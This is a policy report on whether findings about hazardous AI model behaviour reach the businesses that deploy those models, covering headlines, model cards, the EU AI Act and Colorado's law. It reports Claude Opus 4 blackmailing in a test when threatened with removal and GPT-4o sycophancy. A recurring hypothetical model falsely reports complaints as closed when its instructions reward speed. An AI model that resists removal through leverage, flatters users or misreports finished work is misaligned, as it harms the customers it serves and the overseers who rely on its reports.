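The table covers only the headlines and shows which of the six items remained in them. The Opus 4 headlines are from the BBC and Nolan. The GPT-4o headline is from the newsletter, and it adds that OpenAI pulled the update after users reported sycophancy. The Mythos 5.2 headlines are from Pogorelec and Kovacs.

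| Item | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4o | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Blackmail kept, drastic action lost | Kept | Kept |
| Rate | Lost | OpenAI gave none | Replaced by "less" or "fewer" |
| Test conditions | Threat of removal kept, fictional setting and lack of options lost | Kept, since users found the problem in ordinary use | Lost |
| Affected model and setup | Lost, since neither names the model | Kept | Partly kept, with no mention of Fable 5.2 |
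| Advised action | Lost | None needed after the withdrawal | None |
| Uncertainty | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Of the six items, the behaviour was preserved best and the uncertainty worst. The articles included many of the conditions missing from their headlines, so the loss depends heavily on how far a person reads. Headlines are also easy to criticise, because nobody can fit six items into a dozen words. The GPT-4o finding was reported well partly because the story was simple. Everyone who used the updated version of ChatGPT could see the problem, and OpenAI removed the update. Hazards that appear only under certain instructions are harder to put in a headline, but they are the ones deployers can do the most about.

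### Cloud catalogues and what deployers read

The retailer chose its model from a cloud catalogue, so it is more likely to have seen the catalogue page and the developer documentation when deciding than a BBC article. These accounts do not establish what Amazon, Google or Microsoft showed their customers about any of the three findings. A fair comparison would need to distinguish catalogue pages that repeat a finding from those that only link to the system card. A link makes all the information available but leaves the retailer to read more than 100 pages. A summary is quicker to read, but someone has to update it when the developer corrects the card, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

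Deployers could know about a finding even if a catalogue page had no safety information, because they could have read the card, seen the news or had a private briefing from the developer. But publishing a finding does not prove that anyone read it, as Sterling's product cards showed.

Surveys or interviews with deployers would be better evidence, but none of the three cases includes any. The people who left a public record of reading this material are unusual. Willison writes about AI models regularly, and the forum user cared enough to complain. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in a newsletter, worked through the new one section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Such reviewers are useful intermediaries because they evaluate the material as well as summarise it. For example, Mowshowitz tentatively accepts Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk as low but disputes its decision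 on another risk threshold.

However, Mowshowitz has covered so many of these cards that the review concentrates on what is new. That suits regular readers, but a retailer choosing its first model also needs to know about old hazards that remain.

Researchers could ask product teams to name the main hazards of the model they run, then compare the answers with the model's system card. The results might be discouraging, since Dusetzina's review found that even doctors were largely unaware of the FDA's specific recommendations. Developers that host their own models could also collect evidence by notifying every affected customer and counting how many confirm that they have changed their instructions or permissions.

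## Safety information on open-weight models

A developer that hosts its own model can write to every customer when it finds a hazard, and can often fix the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters (weights) of an open-weight model, so its developer usually doesn't know who has a copy and can't change existing copies.

### From upload to application

Suppose the furniture retailer downloads a model instead of renting one from a cloud catalogue. The model might go through five steps before a shopper talks to it:

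1. The developer uploads the weights and a model card to a hosting platform, most often Hugging Face.
2. An engineer at another company downloads the weights, often with a line of code that gives only the model's name.
3. The engineer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as customer-service conversations.
4. The engineer uploads the result under a new name, with a new card. Someone else may then compress it to run on cheaper hardware (quantization) and upload that version too.
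5. The retailer's engineers build the compressed version into their agent.

A warning can get lost at any of these steps. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* that a third of the 1.86 million models they studied had no model card to carry one. Where a card exists, an engineer who downloads the model by name in code never has to open it. Fine-tuning can then make an accurate card wrong, since even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

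Most of the information may disappear when a model is re-uploaded. Laufer and colleagues found that the original model's card was on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. About 30% of derived models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated". A short card could still link to a good one, so what the cards cover is more useful to examine than their length. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted how many fine-tuned models' cards explicitly documented safety aims or measures.

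| Original model | Fine-tuned versions | Cards that documented safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,253 | 60 (5%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 562 | 41 (7%) |
| gemma-3-1b | 324 | 36 (11%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 12 (9%) |

These counts may be somewhat low, because a keyword filter discarded many cards before a language model judged the rest. Most users also download models that are fairly close to the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of changes away from it.

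The best evidence on the last step, from model to application, concerns copyright notices, which common open-source licences require anyone who passes on a model to keep. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,104 links between a properly documented model and an application that used it, and found that the application had kept the notice in 121 cases (5.75%). This figure does not measure how many people know about a hazard, because an engineer can read a safety warning without copying it anywhere. But longer warnings that nobody has to keep are unlikely to be passed on more often than a short, legally required notice.

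### Why the developer cannot recall a model

When OpenAI's GPT-4o update proved sycophantic, the company restored the earlier version in about a day. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) uses that episode to show that the developer of an open-weight model cannot roll it back for every user. Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, which stops many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that copies remain on people's computers and on other sites. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it only helps the users who install it. The developer also cannot count the faulty copies still running, because it has no central way to observe them.

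One advantage of downloading is that the retailer's copy stays the same until its engineers replace it, so a finding about that version remains relevant for as long as they use it. Outside researchers can also examine the weights and may find hazards that the developer missed, but like the developer, they have no list of users to warn.

Since releasing a model's weights is irreversible, Tse and colleagues suggest that developers of riskier models open access in stages. This gives developers time to find hazards while they still control every copy. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote their framework, released its GLM-5.3 model this way in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, others got access later, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

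### What the most popular cards contain

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| Item | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
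| Usage policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The last figure excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Including them would bring the share to about 40%. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Excluding these models is reasonable because a deployer who reads only the card and the licence would not learn that the policy exists.

The 75.2% figure needs more caution because it appears to come from a keyword search. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words linked to 12 categories of risk in a NIST framework. Some of these words are specific, such as "malware" and "phishing", but others are ordinary, such as "availability" and "environment". The word "capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A card that mentions a model's "multilingual capabilities"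 would count in both categories, which are the two most common in the results (288 and 256 models).

The search can also miss real warnings. The earlier sample warning about falsely closed complaints gives the behaviour, its trigger, its frequency and a remedy, but contains none of the keywords. The list also omits "deception" and "sabotage". A keyword search cannot distinguish "we tested for bias" from "we did not test for bias". *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards by depth and found that they often mentioned safety evaluations and limitations but rarely described them in detail.

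The more popular models did not have more thorough documentation. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts, while the developer's identity mattered much more. Meta's and Google's model cards contained many of the keywords, and Qwen's contained few. A large number of downloads is therefore not good evidence to a deployer that a model's risks are well documented. But all 500 models were popular, so the result does not show how they compare with obscure ones.

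*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covered a much wider group, the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. A tool that turns a model's page into a machine-readable record found a safety-risk assessment for 9.76% of the models and technical limitations for 16.74%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 75.2%, because such a tool can miss information in ordinary prose that a keyword search would catch.

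### Vague warnings and hidden heritage

Chae and colleagues have two complaints about the content of the cards. One is that safety sections often rely on broad disclaimers, such as "may generate harmful content", and omit how the developer tested the model, which failures it saw and under what conditions they occurred. If the card does not name a trigger, the retailer cannot look for it in its agent's instructions.

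They also complain about what they call hidden heritage. Developers often train a model partly on text that another model wrote, or use another model to grade its answers. The new model can pick up the other model's behavior this way, including how it refuses requests, even if the two share no weights. Developers rarely disclose these influences in a standard way on model cards.

Suppose a developer discovers that model A reports unfinished work as finished when its instructions reward speed. Model B's developer trained it on thousands of conversations that A wrote. B may have learned the same behaviour, but if B's model card doesn't mention A, a retailer using B has no reason to think that the finding about A applies. Even a complete record of which models were fine-tuned from which would not show the connection, because B was not fine-tuned from A.

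### Flagged models in open-source code

Hugging Face also displays warnings from outside security companies that scan its models. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public software for the names of 16,977 models that one of these companies, Protect AI, had publicly flagged by January 2026.

| Where the names appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
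| Open-source code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories (code projects) |
| Hosted apps on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |
| Declared origin of fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |

One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories. Other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it, and only four of these had moved to a safer file format.

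Nguyen and colleagues also analysed how 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories used flagged models. None of the recurring code patterns included a check of where a model came from or whether its file was intact. Where the code contained conditions, they determined which model to load or whether to download it again. Because the method identifies only common patterns, a few projects may have checked. The researchers also looked more closely at three widely used software frameworks and found 533 places where code loaded a flagged file in a risky way. In 261 of them, the programmer had left out or switched off a safeguard that the software offered.

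These are flaws in files and code, such as a file that can run hidden commands when opened. They differ from hazardous model behaviour, such as lying about finished work. A model's name in a program's code does not prove that the program ever loads the model. The most frequently mentioned model was a Hugging Face test file that programmers mainly use for automated checks.

The study also cannot show that programmers ignored the warnings, because they may have written their code before Protect AI flagged the model. Without the equivalent figure for unflagged models, the 22.1% cannot show whether the flags reduced use. Programmers who saw a flag and chose another model would not appear in the data.

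The study does show that a model's page can carry a warning while thousands of references to the model exist elsewhere. The warning doesn't automatically appear in the code that uses the model, and a programmer who chose the model a year ago has little reason to visit the page again. Similarly, montelukast's boxed warning quickly reduced new prescriptions but not existing ones. Warnings about a model's behaviour will probably reach programmers no better than these security flags. A scanner can automatically check files for known flaws, but finding a behaviour requires tests under the right conditions.

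### Carrying the warning with the model

One remedy is to attach safety information to a model as machine-readable metadata, which the hosting platform would display on the page of every derived model. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) proposes something similar for licences, with an automatic alert if a derived model's terms conflict with the original's. Suitable metadata standards exist, but nothing fills in the metadata automatically. The platform also has to know what a model derives from, and Jewitt and colleagues found that only 29.6% of models on Hugging Face have a declared base model. Researchers can sometimes infer a model's origin from its weights, although Tse and colleagues note that a determined uploader can defeat this.

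Metadata can only pass on what someone wrote, and that information may no longer be true after fine-tuning, which can remove a hazard or make it worse. The platform could therefore display the original warning with a note such as "not retested on this version" until someone repeats the test. For compressed models, *Learning From the Best* (2026) recommends that the model card name the original model and describe the loss of quality. It also suggests that platforms check automatically for missing sections on limitations.

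Chae and colleagues also suggest cryptographically signed model cards. Publishers can already sign software and model files. In the system *Sentry* (2025) describes, the publisher proves its identity, signs the file and records the signature in a public log, so anyone can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) gives the example of NVIDIA, which signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue.

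A signed card would let the retailer confirm that nobody had deleted a warning from the developer's text, but not that the text was true or complete. The original signature also does not cover a modified model, so *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that each party needs to vouch for its own changes. Signatures work well against tampering, but most of the losses described above seem more likely to come from neglect.

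A platform could also make people acknowledge the safety information before they download a model. This might not change much, since a signed form for anaemia drugs made little difference to their overall use, and people could avoid the step by downloading a copy from somewhere else. The main benefit may be a record of which accounts downloaded the model, so that the platform can write to them when the developer finds a new hazard. Acknowledgement would also make usage policies easier to enforce because, as Chae and colleagues note, US courts are often sceptical of terms that a user could only have found through a link.

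The most promising remedy is probably a warning in the software that loads the model. Nguyen and colleagues found that many AI frameworks rely on the same few download functions, so changing those functions would reach many projects. When a program requested a flagged model, the function could display the warning, ask for approval or refuse to continue. Similar tools already check ordinary software packages against lists of known flaws.

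This approach could reach existing users, most of whom would not see a notice on the model's page. But a renamed copy might not match the list, a program that loads a stored file may never contact the platform, and an automated system might write the warning to a log that nobody reads. For hazardous behaviour, someone would also have to maintain a public list of findings by model and version. The warning could be short: "This model has falsely reported finished work when instructions rewarded speed. Check your instructions."

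### Cost and research freedom

Critics of mandatory disclosure point out that nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform people, cost money to produce, can crowd out more useful information and may favour large companies. Chae and colleagues reply that these criticisms mostly concern consumer notices, whereas model card readers have more technical skill. They add that poor voluntary disclosure may lead to stricter regulation, and that a template should not overwhelm readers with items.

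The reply is more convincing for companies than for a student who fine-tunes a model over a weekend and uploads it. It also concerns readers more than the people who have to fill in the forms, and the safety card template that Chae and colleagues propose is several pages long. A fairer minimum for small uploaders would be to name the original model, describe the change and state whether they repeated any safety tests. That would take a few minutes and preserve the link to the original warning.

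Some researchers worry that new requirements would create legal uncertainty and discourage open research. Chae and colleagues answer that clear rules would reduce uncertainty, that standard disclosures would make models easier to compare, and that restrictions would cover only specific high-risk uses. This answer works well for disclosure, which doesn't forbid anything. A researcher who reads that a model falsely closes complaints when told to work quickly can still download it, and knows which instructions to try first. The answer is weaker for usage policies, because each developer decides what to prohibit, and a broad ban on security-related uses could stop someone from testing a model's defences.

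## The European Union's duty to inform downstream providers

Most of the documentation that developers publish is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes some of it compulsory. The rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other businesses' systems. Anyone who supplies such a model in the EU must normally give certain information to the businesses that build on it. The required information is mostly technical and does not include the results of safety tests.

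### Why the retailer is a downstream provider

Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the furniture retailer is both a deployer and a provider. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, including for its own use. The retailer builds its agent from a model, an order database and a refund tool, and runs it under its own brand. Because it integrates a model into its system, it is also what the Act calls a downstream provider.

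The developer is also a provider, but of the model. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that obligations can therefore apply at both levels.

Developers must give the information to downstream providers. If the retailer instead bought a finished agent that a software company sells under its own name, the software company would be the downstream provider and the retailer only a deployer. The developer would then not have to inform the retailer under this duty, although the retailer's shoppers would still lose refunds.

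### What Annex XII lists

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the information to give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act, and contain at least the items in an annex. The developer must keep the information up to date and make it available to businesses that intend to use the model, so the retailer can get it before building anything. This early access is useful because the drug studies suggest that warnings influence decisions to start more than decisions to stop.

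The European Commission's *Annex XII* has 11 items.

| Item | What the retailer would learn |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable types of AI system | Whether the model is meant for customer-service agents |
| Acceptable use policies | What the developer prohibits |
| Release date and methods of distribution | How old the model is and where to get it |
| Interaction with outside hardware and software | How the model can work with the order database |
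| Relevant software versions | Which versions to install |
| Architecture and number of parameters | The model's general design and size |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Whether it accepts photos of a broken chair |
| Licence | The legal terms of use |
| Technical means of integration | Which tools and infrastructure the agent needs |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | How long a conversation can get |
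| Data for training, testing and validation | What kind of data it was, where it came from and how the developer prepared it |

None of these items is a test result, a known risk or a hazardous behaviour. The last one covers the data used in testing but not the results. This is unlikely to be an oversight, because another part of Article 53 requires developers to record evaluation results in a separate technical file. They give that file on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

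A developer could therefore complete all 11 items without mentioning that its model falsely closed 12 complaints in 4,000 test conversations. The annex is only a minimum, so whether that omission would be legal depends on the other requirement, the "good understanding" of limitations. A tendency to fake finished work is surely a limitation of a model that the developer recommends for customer service. But the Act defines neither "limitations" nor "good understanding", and the developer makes the first judgement about both. It could argue that a behaviour seen in 0.3% of tests, under one kind of instruction, is too narrow to count as a limitation.

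### The Model Documentation Form

Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Those that don't follow it have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The code includes a template, the *Model Documentation Form*, which marks who should receive the information in each field. Developers give downstream providers the information marked for them without being asked, but give it to authorities only on request.

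| Information | Downstream providers | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, versions and release dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use policy, intended uses and suitable systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models it was fine-tuned from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Range | Precise figure | Range |
| Integration steps, hardware and software | Yes | No | No |
| Training process and reasons for design choices | No | Yes | Yes |
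| How the developer obtained its data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Measures against unsuitable or biased data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Energy and computing power used in training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test results or known hazardous behaviours | No field | No field | No field |

Some of this division makes sense. A retailer has little use for the energy figures, and the AI Office does not need to know which software to install. The retailer loses more by not seeing the field on how the developer obtained its data, because it covers the models used to generate artificial training data. This information is part of what Chae and colleagues call hidden heritage. If model B was trained on conversations generated by model A, the authorities can find out, but the retailer learns only about models from which B was fine-tuned.

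One field is close to a contraindication on a drug label. In it, the developer describes either the types of system the model suits or the types it should not be integrated into. A developer could use the field to warn against building the model into agents that can issue refunds without a human check. But the developer may choose which to describe, so "suitable for conversational assistants" would be enough.

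The code's most useful provision for the retailer is probably the right to request more information. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires developers that sign it to publish contact details for such requests. They must provide additional information if a downstream provider needs it to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to its own system, or to comply with the Act. They have 14 days to reply, except in exceptional circumstances. They must also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, which could help show what a developer had told its customers if someone later sued under the EU's product liability rules.

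The retailer could write: "Has this model ever reported an action that it had not taken? Under what instructions, and how often?" A developer that knew of the false closures would find it hard to call this information unnecessary. But someone at the retailer has to think of the question, and the most dangerous behaviours may be ones that nobody there has imagined. Asking about every hazardous behaviour relevant to an agent with access to refunds would avoid this problem, but would give the developer more room to decide what is relevant.

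### The safety report for the most capable models

The Act has additional rules for models with systemic risk. A systemic risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market, through a model's reach or through harm to areas such as public health and security. Chae and colleagues note that, in practice, the rules mainly cover models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). According to Prighter's *Annex XI*, the technical file for these models must describe the developer's evaluation strategies and results in detail.

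The code of practice turns this into a safety report. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the measures on an unofficial website. Before releasing a model, the developer must write a report that includes:

- the model's capabilities and propensities, and its standing instructions
- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with an account of how the developer ran and scored the tests
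- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safeguards and their limitations
- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold

A deployer's engineers would want much of this information, but the report goes to the AI Office. The developer must normally submit it by the time the model reaches the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The developer must update the report when something seriously undermines the case for safety, such as a near miss. For its most capable models, it must generally send a new version at least every six months, with a log of what changed and why.

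The public gets much less. Developers must publish a summary only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary gives high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the developer can remove commercially sensitive information and details that would help people defeat the safeguards. The developer does not have to publish a summary if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". The code sets criteria for both models, and the developer must justify in the full report how the models meet them. Developers may publish more than the code requires. Anthropic's system cards, for example, run to more than 100 pages.

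The report's scope is also a problem for the retailer. The code defines deception broadly, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, so a developer may well test for false reports of finished work. But a behaviour that costs furniture shoppers their refunds may not be serious enough to count as a systemic risk, in which case the finding would belong only in the technical file.

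Incident information also goes mainly to the authorities. Developers that sign the code must make it easier for downstream providers and users to report serious incidents. They must then notify the AI Office, and national authorities where applicable, within two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure and within 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Zacherl's copy of the incident measures does not list other businesses that run the same model among the recipients. The code comes closer to helping these businesses in one of its optional examples of a safeguard, which is for developers to offer tools that others can use to reduce systemic risks.

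### One step further, to the user of a high-risk system

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk AI systems, which include software that recognises emotions but probably not the retailer's refund agent. Suppose a software company uses a general-purpose model to build a tool that infers from callers' voices whether they are angry, and sells it to the retailer for its call centre. Suppose also that the model's developer has found that the model sometimes invents a rating when the audio fails to load. The finding has to pass through two more documents before it reaches the retailer.

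One is a written agreement between the developer and the software company. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. Under the amended Article 25, the agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the software company needs to comply fully with the Act. Technical access goes beyond documentation because it could let the company itself reproduce the failure. However, the two businesses have to agree on what is necessary, and a small software company has little bargaining power with a leading developer.

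The other document is the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires for high-risk systems. The Act defines these as the information a provider gives a deployer about, in particular, a system's intended purpose and proper use. The software company could use them to tell the retailer to discard any rating for a call without sound, but only if it knows about the problem, which depends on what the developer disclosed earlier.

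In the same amendment, the European Union included almost exactly the wording that Annex XII lacks. If another business takes over as the provider of an AI system, for example by turning an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider must inform it about "known limitations and failure modes" and, where relevant, supply technical documentation and access for testing. But this rule applies when an AI system's provider changes, so it does not help a business that simply builds on a model. The original provider can also avoid the duty by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

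### Dates after the 2026 delay

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The EU postponed those rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025, although Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* shows that the article on fines for model developers started to apply a year later.

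| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Information duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office can enforce them for new models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| AI Office can enforce them for models already on the market in August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Instructions for use and supplier agreements, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
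| The same, for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Since August 2026, a developer that withholds the required information about a new model has risked a fine, based on the enforcement dates in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). The Commission has sole authority over general-purpose models, so a national regulator that investigates the retailer's agent cannot enforce the developer's duties. The Omnibus also introduced fines for breaching the supplier-agreement and handover rules, but those rules do not apply yet.

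Some high-risk systems may remain outside the new rules for longer. If the software company starts selling its call-centre tool before December 2027, the rules will apply to the tool only if its design later changes significantly. The amended text leaves unclear whether replacing the underlying model counts as such a change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

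### Open-source models and trade secrets

Under Article 53, developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the technical file or the information for downstream providers. This exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. It does not cover models with systemic risk. A retailer that downloads one of the largest open models is therefore entitled to the Annex XII information, while one that downloads a smaller model may have to rely on its model card.

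The open-source exemption could affect many businesses. Chae and colleagues found permissive open-source licences on 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, although some of these models may be too specialised to count as general-purpose. One reasonable argument for the exemption is that paperwork could deter small developers from sharing their work. But a developer that has already found a hazard could describe it in a sentence, and unlike other developers, those who release open-weight models can't fix the problem later.

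The rule on supplier agreements is stricter. It exempts open-source tools and components but explicitly excludes general-purpose models from that exemption. It is unclear how a software company would get a written agreement from the developer of a model it downloaded anonymously.

Trade secrets also limit the duty. Developers must inform downstream providers "without prejudice to" the protection of intellectual property and confidential business information. That is a good reason to withhold a training method or the exact questions in a test, but a poor reason to withhold findings about the model's behaviour, which any customer could observe by running the model under the right conditions.

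The code also requires anyone who receives information from the form to keep its confidential parts secret, so a developer can share sensitive findings without publishing them. But a software company that receives a confidential warning may not feel free to repeat it in the instructions it gives the retailer.

### Is the duty adequate?

The argument that the duty is adequate starts with its standard of "good understanding". This general standard can cover behaviours that nobody had seen when the EU wrote the Act, whereas a fixed list of hazards would soon be out of date. Combined with the 14-day deadline, it lets each business get the information that matters for its own system. The short form also suits the retailer's engineers better than hundreds of pages of test results, most of them about weapons or cyberattacks. There are good reasons to send the full safety report only to the AI Office,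 because wide circulation could help attackers, and if a developer fixes a hazard in the model under the regulator's supervision, every deployer benefits without having to read the report.

The opposing case is that the evidence goes to the AI Office in Brussels, which cannot edit the retailer's instructions. Many hazardous behaviours depend on the deployer's choices, and the quickest remedy for the false closures is to delete a line that rewards speed, which only the retailer can do. The AI Office could press the developer to retrain the model, but this might take months. The authorities also can't simply forward the finding to the retailer, because they must treat what they receive as confidential. The retailer can request the same finding, but only if it knows the finding exists.

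The critics have the better argument on the wording of the rules. The "good understanding" standard could cover hazardous behaviours, but it is less specific than the annex and the form about what to disclose, and a busy developer will just complete the form. How much this matters depends on how the AI Office interprets the standard. If it treated an undisclosed hazard as a breach, developers would have a strong reason to share their findings.

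The EU could also repair the list without passing a new law. Article 53 lets the Commission amend Annex XII in response to technological developments, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments in the Council object. The phrase "known limitations and failure modes" is already in the Act, and the Commission could add it as a twelfth item.

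## US rules on what developers must tell deployers

From 1 January 2027, Colorado law requires developers of certain AI tools to tell deployers in the state about the tools' known limitations and risks, which the EU's list for developers leaves out. The duty covers only AI that helps to make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. The United States has no general duty to disclose hazardous behaviour, so what a deployer can demand to know depends on its state and industry.

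### Colorado's two acts

Colorado passed its first AI act in 2024 to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems. Developers had to document their systems and use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. If the attorney general sued a developer that had supplied the required documents, the court would presume that the developer had used reasonable care unless the state showed otherwise.

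The act never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could still delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

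*Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, compares the old and new duties, as does a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

| | 2024 act | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "High-risk" AI systems | Tools that materially influence decisions in seven areas, such as employment, lending and housing |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
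| Documentation for deployers | Yes | Yes |
| Newly discovered risks | Developer tells deployers and the attorney general about discrimination risks within 90 days | Developer tells deployers about changed limitations within a reasonable time |
| Public inventory of uses | Yes | No |
| Annual impact assessments | Yes | No |

Under the 2024 act's duty of care, a developer that documented a discriminatory tool but kept selling it unchanged could still have broken the law. The replacement drops that duty, so a developer can comply with it by providing accurate documentation, although other laws on discrimination and product liability still apply.

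For hazardous behaviour in general, losing the old duty of care matters less than it may seem. The duty covered only discrimination, so false reports from a tool about finished work would not have breached it. The loss of the 90-day deadline probably matters more, because under the 2024 act the discovery of a risk was enough to start the 90 days.

### What a deployer will receive

The hypothetical furniture retailer's refund agent falls outside the new act because refunds are not in any of the seven areas it covers. If the retailer also bought software to rank applicants for jobs in its Denver warehouse, the software's developer would have to provide five kinds of information, because the act covers hiring.

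| Required information | What the retailer might read |
|---|---|
| Intended uses, and known harmful or inappropriate uses | "Ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. Do not use it to choose whom to dismiss." |
| Categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them | "Job applications and performance ratings from US warehouses" |
| Known limitations, including risks and circumstances in which nobody should use the tool | "Ranks applicants too low if they have gaps in their employment." |
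| Instructions for use, monitoring and human review | "Have a trained recruiter read every application with a gap of more than a year." |
| Information the retailer needs for its own notices to applicants | The tool's name and version, and the personal data it uses |

The developer must write this so that a deployer can reasonably understand it. It can protect trade secrets, but it must notify the deployer if it withholds information needed for the notices. This rule is small but useful because developers usually don't flag the gaps in their system cards.

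Annex XII lacks the third item. That item still provides much less than a drug label would, because the act does not require the developer to disclose test results, how often the problem occurs or what triggers it. The statement "may rank some qualified applicants too low" might satisfy the act, but would give the retailer nothing to check. The duty also covers only what the developer knows, so a developer that tests less has less to disclose. In a product liability case, by contrast, a court can consider what a company could have known.

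### When the tool changes

Developers must notify each deployer of material updates, substantial modifications, and changes to a tool's intended use, limitations or risk mitigation. An update is material if the developer knows, or should know, that it is likely to affect the tool's outputs or performance in its intended use. Material updates include changes to the model's parameters and default settings, but not routine maintenance or cosmetic changes.

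Public release notes are enough only if the developer also tells each deployer directly that it has published them. Sterling's revised product cards would not have been enough, because the company did not write to all doctors until years later.

The deadline is weaker, because "within a reasonable time" could mean a week or several months. It is also less clear whether a developer must give notice when it discovers a hazard in a version that has not changed. The best reading is probably that the developer must add the hazard to the known limitations, and that this change requires a notice. But a developer could argue that only its knowledge of the tool's limitations had changed, not the limitations themselves. The 2024 act's rule left less room for that argument.

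### The model behind the tool

The ranking software probably runs on a language model from another company, and a finding about that model may never enter this system. A company that makes a component counts as a developer under the act only if it designed, marketed or otherwise intended the component for use in such a decision tool. It does not count if someone builds the component into a tool without the company's actual knowledge.

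The Colorado General Assembly also excluded general chat technology that nobody markets or intends for consequential decisions, if its usage policy forbids such decisions. A model developer can therefore stay outside the act fairly easily. It could know that its model invents employment histories when a CV is hard to read and still owe the software company no notice under the act. The software company would have to learn of the problem from a system card, a contract or its own tests before it could tell the retailer about it.

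### Who is at fault when a deployer goes beyond the intended use

In discrimination lawsuits over decisions that a covered tool influenced, the act requires courts to determine how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for.

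Suppose the retailer uses the ranking software to decide which warehouse workers to dismiss, and a dismissed worker sues for age discrimination. If the developer offered the software only for hiring, it is not liable under this rule, and the retailer is responsible for its own decision. If the retailer used the software for hiring and it ranked older applicants too low, both companies could be at fault. A court might then reasonably assign more fault to the developer if it knew about the bias and didn't disclose it, or to the retailer if it ignored a warning.

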